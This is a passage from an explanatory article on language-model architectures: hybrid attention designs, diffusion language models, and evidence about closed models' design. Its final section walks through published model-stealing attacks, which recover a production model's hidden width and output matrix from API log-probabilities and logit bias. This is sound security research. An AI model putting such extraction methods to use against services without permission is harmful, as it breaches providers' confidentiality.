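| Kimi Linear (2025) | Kimi Delta Attention | 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (2026) | Gated DeltaNet | 10 of 40, gated |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Kimi Delta Attention | 24 of 93, gated latent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Kimi Delta Attention | 24 of 93, gated sparse |

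*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) lists other hybrids, including OLMo Hybrid and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H. It also counts models that mix full attention with sliding windows, such as Gemma 4, as hybrids.

Jamba and Kimi K3 use no rotary positions in their attention layers. Recurrent layers process tokens in order, so the vectors that reach the attention layers already carry some information about position. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, removing rotary positions improved performance on long texts.

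The same researchers compared the two ways of saving memory, window layers and linear layers, in hybrids with three such layers for every full-attention layer. They trained models of 376 million to 1 billion parameters on texts of 4,000 tokens, tested them on longer ones, then continued training on texts of 32,000 tokens. The window hybrids did better on texts longer than any in their training, but the linear hybrids did better after the long-text training. Both kinds had lower training loss than a pure transformer with rotary positions, so at these sizes hybrids don't have to give up quality for speed.

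Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 were trained separately, but they use closely related layers in almost the same proportions. As with MoE models, pairing hybrids from different developers adds less architectural variety than a firm might expect from their names.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax built its MiniMax-Text-01 and M1 models as hybrids of full attention and Lightning Attention, a linear layer without the delta rule. M2, released in October 2025, uses full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) explained the reversal in an article titled *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

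MiniMax's main reason was that ordinary tests had missed a problem. When it built Text-01, small hybrids scored as well as full attention on the benchmarks then in use, including MMLU and the long-document test LongBench. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires a model to chain several facts together. MiniMax devised substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But it couldn't tell whether the match would hold at a still larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Finding out would have taken a great deal of computing.

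Linear attention also had practical drawbacks. MiniMax expects it to become more efficient than full attention at a few thousand tokens, which fits the estimate of 2,700 for Kimi K3's memory. But many linear layers leave GPUs waiting for data, and their recurrent state is more sensitive to rounding than a KV cache. M1 had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. A KV cache also makes it easier to reuse earlier text in a conversation. A server can cut the cache back to any earlier token, but it can't simply subtract later tokens from a recurrent state, so it has to save copies of the state along the way.

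The technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) says MiniMax found no efficient attention variant that reliably matched full attention in reasoning, coding and agent tasks. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* calls the results "definitive". MiniMax's own account is more cautious, because it describes experiments the company hadn't run. Sun, M2's head of pretraining, also stressed in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that work on efficient attention was continuing. MiniMax chose sparse attention for M3.

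Moonshot and MiniMax reached opposite conclusions within days of each other. Their linear layers differed, which may explain part of the disagreement, and each company chose its own tests. Kimi K3 has since shown that a hybrid can compete at the frontier, but it may still have the multi-hop weakness. Checking this would require comparing it with a full-attention model of the same size trained on the same data.

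### What a fixed state loses

The toy state from the delta rule runs out of capacity after two facts because a third perpendicular key can't exist in two dimensions. The state is (45, 12), and the keys for its two facts are perpendicular. Suppose the contract also sets a late fee of 5%, with the key (0.6, 0.8). The state predicts 36.6 for this key, so the delta rule with $\alpha=\beta=1$ subtracts 31.6 times the key and leaves (26.0, −13.3). The late fee now reads correctly as 5, but the payment term reads as 26 days instead of 45, and 26 isn't in the contract.

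A real state has thousands of dimensions, so this interference sets in later and more gradually. Earlier work proved that the longest text from which a recurrent model can reliably retrieve information grows at most in proportion to the size of its state. Retrieval got worse with length for the purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, which scored 100 on the shortest texts and 32 on the longest in one test that hides a fact in a longer text.

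State-space models may also be worse at copying. Pióro and colleagues noticed that one of their MoE-Mamba models had a lower average prediction error than a comparable MoE transformer, but the transformer more often ranked the correct next token first. They suspect this is because attention can copy earlier tokens exactly, while the state-space model keeps only a compressed history, though they didn't test this directly. If they're right, two models with similar average error can still fail on different tokens.

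*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, October 2026) found that a full state isn't the only cause. Each prompt named a person, listed a phonebook of invented names with ten-digit numbers, and then asked for that person's number. Because the model had the name in advance, it needed to keep only ten digits. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2, one of the two models in the study, has a state of 1,048,576 values in each of its 56 layers.

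The NVIDIA model's accuracy fell steadily as the phonebook grew from 20 entries to 200. Mistral's Codestral Mamba, a coding model with 7.3 billion parameters, did better but showed the same trend up to 500 entries. Adding the word "target" in front of the right entry lengthened the prompt by at most two tokens, but more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long phonebooks. The model could evidently store and recall the number, but it often failed to store it without the label.

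The gates were responsible for the difference in accuracy. For each phonebook, the researchers copied the gates $\Delta$ on the ten digits from the run with the label into the run without it. This raised accuracy almost to the labelled level, and the reverse swap lowered it to the unlabelled level. Multiplying those ten gates by a large enough factor brought accuracy close to 100%, and shrinking them brought it close to zero.

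Mamba computes each gate from the current token's vector, and in the early layers a digit's vector contains little about a question that came hundreds of tokens earlier. Simple classifiers trained on the internal vectors could distinguish the right entry from the others after one or two layers with the label, but only after nearly ten without it. The gates took roughly another ten layers to become fully informative. The gates that mattered most for accuracy were in the early and middle layers, so several of those layers had already failed to store the number.

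The study covers one artificial task and only Mamba-2, because larger models of the newer Mamba-3 don't exist. Gated DeltaNet also computes its gates from the current token, so it may have the same delay, though the study didn't test it. For the law firm, the result means that asking about the payment term before supplying the contract wouldn't necessarily help a purely recurrent model find the term.

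### The 2025 study of reversed sequences

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, found a weakness in Mamba unrelated to long texts. They trained small models on synthetic puzzles. In one, the model sees five orderings of the same three numbers, then one of the five reversed, and must identify which ordering was reversed. Transformers learned this easily, but Mamba struggled.

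The cause was the short convolution before the state update. It blends each token with the tokens before it, with a different weight for each position, so "1234" and "4321" produce blended vectors that are hard to match. Mamba improved considerably when the researchers added a path around the convolution, together with position information. The state-space part could therefore do the matching when it received unblended tokens.

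Another puzzle tested what the models infer about cases they've never seen. Tokens 1 to 4 each stand for an operation, such as "move five places to the right", and a pair of tokens applies two of them to a number. Of the 16 possible pairs, 14 followed this rule in training. The pair 34 had an unrelated meaning, and the researchers left 43 out of training. A model could apply the general rule to 43, or give it the same meaning as 34 because it contains the same tokens in reverse.

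Mamba applied the general rule in nearly all the settings where it learned anything. Earlier work had found that transformers can learn either this rule or a different solution, depending on the size of their random starting weights. Mamba solved the puzzle almost entirely through the convolution. When the researchers blocked the state-space connections from the relevant tokens, the answers hardly changed over 480 test sequences per pair.

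This is more relevant to shared errors than the retrieval failure is, because it shows that two models trained on the same data can complete a missing pattern differently when their designs differ, so that on some inputs only one of them errs. These models had only a few layers and an artificial task, so it is unknown whether the result carries over to large models trained on ordinary text.

### How attention layers repair the weakness

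In a hybrid model, a full-attention layer can read earlier text directly, even when the recurrent layers have lost it. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *HydraHead* that retrieval needs little full attention. In a pretrained transformer, only a few attention heads, mostly in the deeper layers, contributed much to the right answer in a long-text retrieval task. They kept full attention for those heads and replaced the rest with linear attention. Their hybrid, with seven linear heads for every full-attention head, matched the overall performance of a hybrid with three linear layers for every full-attention layer.

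This fix also removes much of the difference between a hybrid and a transformer. When a hybrid answers correctly because its attention layers found the amendment, it relies on the same mechanism as a pure transformer and may fail when that mechanism fails.

Missing attention layers are harder to make up for when one lookup depends on another. Suppose page 5 of a contract lists prices by tier, page 40 assigns tiers by region, and page 70 gives the customer's region. A recurrent layer processes the price table before it reaches the information that determines which row matters, so it has to store the whole table or risk losing that row. Ye and colleagues studied an abstract version of this task, with a chain of $L$ dependent lookups and the tables in the reverse of the order in which they are needed.

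They proved that a model can't solve it with $L-1$ full-attention layers, even if each is followed by $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers, as long as

$$H\,d\,p \le n^{2^{-4L-2}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the dimension of each head, $p$ the number of bits per number and $n$ the length of the text. A full-attention model with $L+1$ layers can solve the task, and its size needs to grow only very slowly with $n$. When the task requires two lookups, three full-attention layers are enough, but one full-attention layer combined with 4,096 linear layers is not. The result applies to every layer that works as a recurrence, including Mamba and Gated DeltaNet.

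The condition on $n$ limits how far this result applies to real models. For two lookups, the right-hand side is $n^{1/1024}$, which is about 1.01 for a text of a million tokens. Even if $Hdp$ were only 1,000, the proof would apply only to texts longer than $10^{3072}$ tokens. The task also forbids writing down intermediate results, and a small one-layer transformer can solve it when that is allowed. Small transformers with $L$ full-attention layers fail too, so the proof shows that linear layers can't substitute for the last few full-attention layers, but not that hybrids are worse than transformers in general. Ye and colleagues call the task theoretical and say that its practical implications need testing.

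MiniMax's hybrid did fall behind on multi-hop reasoning, the kind of task the proof describes. But Liu and colleagues found the opposite at small scale, and *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) argues that mixing the two kinds of layer can shorten the intermediate working a model needs. A hybrid combines attention, which is good at finding a stored item, with recurrence, which is good at keeping a changing quantity up to date, such as a payment term that several amendments revise. Whether it outperforms attention alone therefore probably depends on the task.

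### Turning existing transformers into hybrids

Training a large hybrid from scratch is expensive, so several groups convert trained transformers instead. In *Distill-then-Replace*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear replacement for every attention block of a model. Using about 100 million tokens of text, they minimised the squared difference between the outputs of each replacement and the original block, given the same input. They then swapped in the replacements one at a time, each time choosing the layer that gave the best validation score on the target task.

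The experiments covered three models, three types of linear attention and 18 tasks, for a total of 162 settings. In 132 of them, the best hybrid matched or beat the original model on the test set. In the other 30, it scored 1.8 points lower on average. Some gains were large, such as Llama-3.1-8B's rise on the HumanEval coding test from 58.5 with its own layers to 65.2 with four Gated DeltaNet layers.

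These hybrids are closer to their originals than the headline figure suggests. The models have 28 or 32 layers, and the best hybrid replaced only one or two of them in 72 of the 162 settings, and never more than 13. On the GSM8K maths problems, no best hybrid replaced more than three layers, and seven of the nine still scored slightly below the original. Because the search picks the best of dozens of variants for each task, some of the gains may be due to chance in the validation set. Xia and colleagues also chose a separate set of layers for each task, which a general-purpose model can't do.

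When a conversion replaces most of a model's full-attention layers, the choice of which ones to keep matters more. There are 1,184,040 ways to choose the 7 layers that keep full attention in a 28-layer model. MiniMax found that a pretrained model's retrieval heads form early, that further training hardly changes them, and that identifying them all by hand was almost impossible.

Lan, Zheng and colleagues automated the choice with a method called FlashMorph. For every layer $l$, it mixes the output of the original attention with that of a trained linear replacement:

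$$H^{(l)}_{\text{mix}} = \alpha^{(l)}H^{(l)}_{\text{full}} + \big(1-\alpha^{(l)}\big)H^{(l)}_{\text{lin}}$$

The optimiser adjusts only the numbers $\alpha^{(l)}$, using texts with hidden passkeys that the model must recall. A penalty on their sum pushes each towards zero unless that would change the model's internal vectors too much. The layers with the highest values keep full attention. Selecting layers this way takes 20 million tokens, compared with 234 million to 50 billion for earlier methods that search or score the layers.

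But the final hybrid doesn't mix outputs, and its weights change in later training, so a layer that looked important during selection may not be important afterwards. In *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore test complete hybrids during selection and train the weights at the same time. On small Qwen3 models, this raised the average score on RULER, the long-text test, by 2.4 points over FlashMorph, with gains of about one point or less on other tests. HydraHead, also a conversion, started from Qwen3-1.7B and, after training on only 15 billion tokens, improved retrieval at 512,000 tokens by more than 69% over the original model.

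A converted hybrid has a new architecture but keeps much of the original model's knowledge. Xia and colleagues froze each model's embeddings, feed-forward blocks and output matrix, so the hybrid inherits any knowledge stored there, including errors. The FlashMorph methods then train the hybrid to reproduce the original's probabilities for every next token, which rewards it for giving the same wrong answers with the same confidence. If the law firm's first model is Qwen3 and its second is a hybrid converted from Qwen3, the two may lose track of different details in a long contract, but they will probably give the same answer about what payment term is usual.

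## Diffusion language models

Like the toy model, a hybrid model adds one token at a time and can't change "loudly" once it has added it after "barked". A diffusion language model drafts a whole stretch of text at once, starting from masked or random tokens, and refines it over several passes.

Diffusion changes the order in which a model writes text more than it changes the layers. It replaces autoregression and not the transformer, as a commenter reminded the software developer Willison (2025) when he tried Google's first diffusion language model. LLaDA, an open diffusion model, has ordinary transformer blocks without the limit $j \le i$ in the attention sums, so every token attends to the text on both sides of it. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, copied the layer configuration of Qwen2.5-7B exactly. If "architecture" covers only the layers and their connections, such models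 closely resemble autoregressive ones. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, use the word for the whole computation, including the repeated passes, and by that definition the difference looks much larger.

### Learning to fill in masks

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text $x$, the program draws a random number $t$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask with probability $t$. The model then predicts all the masked tokens at once from the damaged text $\tilde{x}$. The optimiser minimises

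$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in S}\log p(x_i\mid\tilde{x})\Big]$$

where $S$ is the set of masked positions, $x_i$ is the right token at position $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training texts and random draws.

If "the dog barked at the cat" is masked with $t = 0.5$, the masks might fall on "dog", "at" and "cat". If the model then gives the right words probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is 2 × (1.61 + 0.22 + 2.30) = 8.27. The loss includes the factor $1/t$ because a text at $t = 0.9$ has about nine times as many masks as one at $t = 0.1$ and would otherwise count about nine times as much.

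The masks fall in different places each time, so the model learns to predict tokens in many orders. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out that left to right is only one of these orders. Older masked models such as BERT hide a fixed share of the tokens, while LLaDA also trains on texts that are almost entirely masks, because it has to start writing from that state.

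### Three passes over one sentence

To generate text, the program adds a row of masks after the prompt and lowers $t$ from 1 to 0 in steps. In each pass, the model predicts every masked token. On a step from $t$ to $s$, the program masks again the fraction $s/t$ of those predictions with the lowest probability. With six masks and three passes, $t$ goes from 1 to 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so each pass makes two tokens permanent. The probabilities below are invented.

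| Pass | Text the model reads | Guesses for the masks | New permanent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | the (0.95), dog (0.70), chased (0.30), the (0.40), the (0.50), cat (0.85) | the, cat |
| 2 | the □ □ □ □ cat | dog (0.90), barked (0.45), at (0.55), the (0.92) | dog, the |
| 3 | the dog □ □ the cat | barked (0.80), at (0.90) | barked, at |

An autoregressive model would need six passes for the same sentence. The diffusion model's first draft was "the dog chased the the cat", and its second pass replaced "chased" with "barked". In this scheme, the model can replace a guess but not a token that has become permanent.

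Google's DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of masks, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). After each pass, the program replaces tokens predicted with low confidence with new random ones, so any token can still change on a later pass.

The doubled "the" in the first draft is a typical error when a model fills several positions at once, because it guesses each word without taking into account its other guesses in the same pass. Suppose that in the third pass "barked at" is right with probability 60% and "chased away" with 40%. The model gives "barked" 60% and "chased" 40% in one position, and "at" 60% and "away" 40% in the next. If the program draws the two words independently, it writes "barked away" or "chased at" 48% of the time. An autoregressive model avoids these mismatches because it chooses the second word based on the first.

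Taking the most probable word in each position would fix this example. Filling one position per pass would too, but it would give up the speed. DiffusionGemma accepts only tokens with low uncertainty and feeds its probabilities into the next pass. It still sometimes repeats a word endlessly ("the the the"), which its developers blame on the small number of passes.

### Block diffusion

A pure diffusion model recomputes the whole text in every pass, so Nie, Zhu and colleagues couldn't use a KV cache. The program must also set the number of masks in advance.

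Block diffusion avoids both problems by splitting the answer into blocks and writing them from left to right, with several diffusion passes per block. A block of one token would make the model autoregressive, and a block as long as the answer would make it a pure diffusion model. DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens. It first processes the prompt with ordinary left-to-right attention and caches the keys and values. It then refines a block, in which every token can attend to the cached prompt and to every other token in the block. When the block is finished, the model processes it from left to right, adds its keys and values to the cache and starts the next block. Google calls this "block-autoregressive multi-canvas sampling".

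If the law firm used DiffusionGemma for a 600-token summary, the model would write it in three blocks. Once it started the second block, it could not change a 30-day payment term in the first. Diffusion would affect only how the model writes the summary. It would read the 80-page contract the same way as Google's autoregressive Gemma 4, so it could miss the amendment on page 78 for the same reasons.

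### Open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters

*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares three diffusion models with an autoregressive model of similar size. The paper's own model, iLLaDA, is a successor to LLaDA that generates text in blocks.

| | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | iLLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | diffusion | diffusion | diffusion | left to right |
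| Starting weights | random | Qwen2.5 7B | random | random |
| Training tokens | 2.3T | 18T + 0.6T | 12T | 18T |
| MMLU, base model | 65.9 | 69.5 | 74.8 | 71.9 |
| GSM8K, base model | 70.3 | 77.2 | 81.9 | 78.9 |
| HumanEval, base model | 35.4 | 57.9 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Average of 8 tests, base model | 51.1 | 61.4 | 63.9 | 63.3 |
| Average of 7 tests, after instruction training | 54.5 | 60.2 | 67.1 | 77.1 |

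The base version of iLLaDA matches Qwen, but the instruction-trained version is ten points behind. Nie, Min and colleagues think this is mostly because Qwen, unlike iLLaDA, also had reinforcement learning, which is plausible but untested. They say they have no fully matched autoregressive model to compare with. All these scores come from developers of diffusion models, and Nie, Min and colleagues took the figures for Dream and Qwen from the Dream paper.

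### Larger and commercial models

Most of the larger diffusion models date from 2026. Google built DiffusionGemma from the finished weights of a Gemma 4 model with 25.2 billion total parameters and 3.8 billion active, using less than a tenth of that model's training tokens. NVIDIA released a 14-billion-parameter model that can generate text either by diffusion or one token at a time (*Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, 2026). The LLaDA family has reached 100 billion parameters, and *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) continues its mixture-of-experts branch.

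DiffusionGemma can still write left to right, so Google could test the same weights both ways. The table gives scores with written reasoning switched on, and speeds for a single user. Speeds and answer lengths are averages over seven tests.

| | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 26B | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
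| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 |
| Tokens per answer | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 | 3,882 |

Google's test results for its competitors should be read with some caution. LLaDA 2.1 Flash, a 100-billion-parameter model, scored 80.0 on the competition problems but 45.0 on the far easier school problems. A fault in the test set-up seems more likely than a real weakness of that size.

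DiffusionGemma is fast because it settles a block of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, or roughly 20 tokens per pass, and each pass takes only about three times as long as a single-token pass of Gemma 4. With one user, an autoregressive model spends most of its time moving weights and cached text from memory, so the extra arithmetic costs little. The mixture-of-experts design pays off less, though. One token uses 8 routed experts per layer, while a block of 256 tokens uses about 84 of the 128 between them. From around 32 simultaneous users, Gemma 4 produces more text in total than DiffusionGemma. (Gemma 4's speed of 303 includes a method that drafts several tokens ahead, and without it the figure is 204.)

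Few independent measurements exist. In *DiffusionGemma*, Willison (2026) reports generating 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds (about 550 per second) through NVIDIA's public service. That figure includes network delays and may reflect different hardware. A year earlier, he had recorded Google's Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens per second. Google promised that Gemini Diffusion would match the quality of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at five times the speed, but he had seen no independent benchmarks, and by June 2026 Google had announced nothing more about the model.

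Mercury, from the start-up Inception, is the main commercial family. According to *Text Generation by Diffusion*, the first two Mercury Coder models wrote 737 and 1,109 tokens per second on an H100 chip, compared with 207 for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B. Both scored lower than DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite on all six coding tests. Inception claimed that Mercury 2 writes 1,009 tokens per second on newer chips, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. Google measured Mercury 2 at 600 tokens per second through a public interface. Ermon, Inception's chief executive, claims in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* that the latest model writes 1,107 tokens per second and is comparable to small commercial models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. He also believes it is the largest diffusion language model anyone has trained, but Inception hasn't published the size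 of its Mercury models.

### Reversed text and missing middles

Autoregressive models have a weakness called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. Such a model is trained only to predict later text from earlier text, whereas a masked diffusion model is trained to predict in both directions.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues tested this on 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems. They gave each model one line and asked for either the next or the previous one.

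| Line to supply | LLaDA 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 48.8 | 75.9 | 82.7 |
| Previous | 42.4 | 38.0 | 34.3 |

LLaDA's forward and reverse scores are much closer together, as the theory predicts, but mainly because it is much worse at predicting the next line. In the reverse direction it beats Qwen by 4.4 points, or about 22 of the 496 pairs. Nie, Zhu and colleagues call this a large margin, but the gap could be partly due to chance.

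The difference is even smaller for infilling. A diffusion model can write the missing middle of a text without special training because it always generates by filling in gaps. On a version of HumanEval in which the model fills a gap in a program, LLaDA scored 73.8 and the autoregressive Llama 3 8B scored 73.3.

### Planning

The models differ most clearly on puzzles whose parts constrain one another. Ye, Xie and colleagues tested the base models with a few worked examples in the prompt, without training them on the tasks. In Countdown, a model must combine four numbers to reach a fifth. The Sudoku grids were four by four, and the travel task required an itinerary that fits given flights and lengths of stay.

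| Task | Dream 7B | LLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 16.0 | 13.2 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Sudoku | 81.0 | 46.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Trip planning | 17.8 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 8.7 |

In one Countdown problem, the goal was to make 41 from 81, 84, 82 and 42. Qwen began with 84 − 81 = 3 and 82 − 42 = 40 and ended with 13.33. Dream reached 41 with 82 − 81 = 1, 84 − 1 = 83 and 83 − 42 = 41. A model that can settle the last step first has an obvious advantage here. Dream was built from Qwen's weights, so the comparison is fairly close, although Dream also trained on another 580 billion tokens of text, mathematics and code. LLaDA, which doesn't use Qwen's weights, shows the same advantage.

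Other groups' results are weaker. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists Dream-7B at 9.3%, 2.1% and 14.0% on Sudoku for three output lengths, far below 81%. The prompts or puzzles may differ, but an advantage that depends so heavily on the set-up is hard to rely on. DiffusionGemma solved none of Google's Sudoku test puzzles before its developers fine-tuned it on Sudoku, and 84.4% after. They didn't fine-tune Gemma 4 on the same puzzles, so the result doesn't show that diffusion was responsible for the improvement.

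### Revising earlier tokens

Google illustrates revision with an arithmetic problem, 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², which the models were told to answer first and explain afterwards. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps, found −25 and added a correction. DiffusionGemma's first draft also had −1, but this changed to −15 and then to −25 as the steps below it took shape, so the finished text gave the correct answer first.

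This is one example that the developers picked, with written reasoning switched off. Most capable models now reason before they answer, and a model that does so rarely needs to go back and revise. Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found cases in which later tokens influenced earlier ones. But the likely tokens at intermediate passes were mostly guesses at the final text, and the researchers saw little sign of other reasoning between passes. When they limited the information carried between passes to the eight most probable tokens per position, the model's scores didn't drop.

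### Do they fail on different questions?

There appears to be no published measurement of how often a diffusion model and an autoregressive model get the same questions wrong, and no test of having them vote or check each other's answers. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) reports the closest result. The researchers improved a diffusion model in two ways, by diffusion post-training and by transferring the weight changes from autoregressive post-training. A weighted average of the two versions beat both, and the researchers conclude that the gains are partly complementary. Both versions generate text by diffusion, however, so the result is stronger evidence about differences between post-training methods than between generation methods.

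Overall scores don't show whether GPT-4o and LLaDA fail on the same questions. On the reversed poems, GPT-4o fails on 65.7% of the pairs and LLaDA on 57.6%. With those rates, both models could fail on anywhere from 23.3% to 57.6% of the pairs, and they would both fail on 37.8% if their errors were independent.

The two modes of DiffusionGemma would make an unusually good test of whether the generation method affects which errors a model makes, since they share the same weights. On AIME, the diffusion mode is wrong 30.9% of the time and the left-to-right mode 15.8%, so the method changes some answers. Google doesn't report whether the diffusion mode ever succeeds where the other fails, which is what a firm would want from a second model. The diffusion mode also produces shorter reasoning, which could account for many of the extra errors.

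A few controlled comparisons exist. Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1 billion parameters, using the same layers and data. The two performed about equally well on six tests, but only the scores were published. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a much smaller matched pair. Among 1,000 generated texts, 93.4% of the diffusion model's openings were unique, against 3.3% for the autoregressive model, though the diffusion model's texts were less fluent. The two models clearly write differently, but that doesn't show whether they get different facts wrong.

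Diffusion and autoregressive models can be expected to share many factual errors. LLaDA did better than Llama 3 8B at school maths (70.7 against 53.1) and worse at HellaSwag, a common-sense test (72.5 against 79.1). Nie, Zhu and colleagues suspect that differences in the training data explain both gaps. When NVIDIA trained one model with both the diffusion and autoregressive objectives, accuracy in the two modes rose and fell together. Diffusion probably changes errors of planning and order more than errors of knowledge.

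Several of the best diffusion models, like converted hybrids, get their knowledge from an existing autoregressive model. Only about 3% of Dream's training tokens came after its conversion from Qwen, and DiffusionGemma started from a trained Gemma 4. iLLaDA wasn't converted from an autoregressive model, but its maximum length is 8,192 tokens, about a sixth of the length of the law firm's contract. Mercury 2.5 accepts 260,000 tokens, but Inception hasn't said what it trained the model on or whether it started from an autoregressive one.

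## What can be learned about the architecture of closed models

Inception publishes Mercury's speed and context length but not its size or layers, and the largest developers disclose about as little. Their models are closed, which means customers can send text to a server and get text back but can't download the weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave neither the architecture nor the model's size, and that Google withheld the same details for PaLM 2.

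Outsiders' evidence about a closed model's architecture includes, roughly from strongest to weakest, the developer's own statements, open-weight models from the same developer, measurements through the public interface, estimates from price and speed, and leaks. More detailed claims tend to come from the weaker sources.

### Statements by the developer

Google's technical reports describe Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformers. Google has little reason to misdescribe its own models, so these descriptions can be trusted. But the reports don't give the number of experts, the width or the share of parameters active for each token. That share varies widely among open MoE models, from about 3% in Kimi K2 to about 28% in Mixtral 8x7B.

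Such statements also cover only the models they name. Later Gemini models probably use a mixture of experts too, but that is an inference from the fact that developers seldom abandon a method that saves so much computation.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone can read their design in the published files. Both are MoE models that use four experts per token, and the larger one has 128 experts per layer. Both use grouped-query attention and alternate between full and sliding-window attention. OpenAI said it trained them with techniques from its most advanced internal models.

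The release of gpt-oss shows that OpenAI can build mixture-of-experts (MoE) models and makes it more likely that its closed models are MoE models too. It is weaker evidence about the details of their design, because OpenAI designed gpt-oss to run on one data-centre chip or a good laptop, while its closed models run on large clusters and serve many users at once. A company may also leave its best ideas out of a model that competitors can inspect.

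Inferring a closed model's architecture from the same company's open models can give the wrong answer. Google's open Gemma 3 family, from 2025, used only dense feed-forward layers, while its closed Gemini 2.5, from the same year, was a mixture-of-experts model.

### Measuring a model's width from its scores

In 2024, two groups showed that a closed model's output scores reveal its width. A model's last step multiplies a vector $x$ of length $h$ (the width) by an output matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $v$ vocabulary entries:

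$$z = Wx$$

This gives $v$ scores, but they all depend on only $h$ numbers, so the lists of scores from any number of prompts can cover at most $h$ independent directions.

The toy model has a width of 2 and three candidate words, whose output rows are (1, 1) for "loudly", (0, 1) for "at" and (1, 0) for "dog". Suppose three prompts produce the final vectors shown here.

| Prompt | Final vector (hidden) | "loudly" | "at" | "dog" |
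|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| B | (0.2, 1.4) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| C | (1, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The scores for C are exactly 0.625 times the sum of those for A and B. The scores for every further prompt are also some weighted sum of A's and B's, so an observer who sees only the scores can conclude that the width is 2.

Meta's LLaMA 7B outputs a list of 32,000 scores for each prompt but has a width of only 4,096, so after 4,096 suitable prompts every new list is a mixture of the earlier ones. Rounding makes the match slightly inexact, so Carlini and colleagues computed singular values, which measure how far the lists spread in each independent direction, and looked for the point where these fall sharply to almost zero. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of sizeable values rose with each query and stopped at 2,048. The method was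 off by at most one for five of the six open models they tested. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial services never returned all the scores. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to chosen tokens' scores, a feature meant for encouraging or blocking particular words. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the usual favourite $R$. If $y$ is a log-probability that the service returns, then

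$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

These differences also depend on only $h$ numbers, so the argument still works. Each query reveals four differences. Finding the width takes slightly more tokens and slightly more prompts than the width itself. For a width of 2,048, about 2,100 of each would be enough, which means 2,100 × 2,100 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.1 million very short queries.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. They also recovered the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for an estimated $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, they also recovered the whole output matrix, up to an unknown linear transformation.

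Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. The singular values of nearly 6,000 outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The researchers guessed a width of 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make the width look larger. The guess is reasonable, but it requires about 500 of the outputs to have been faulty.

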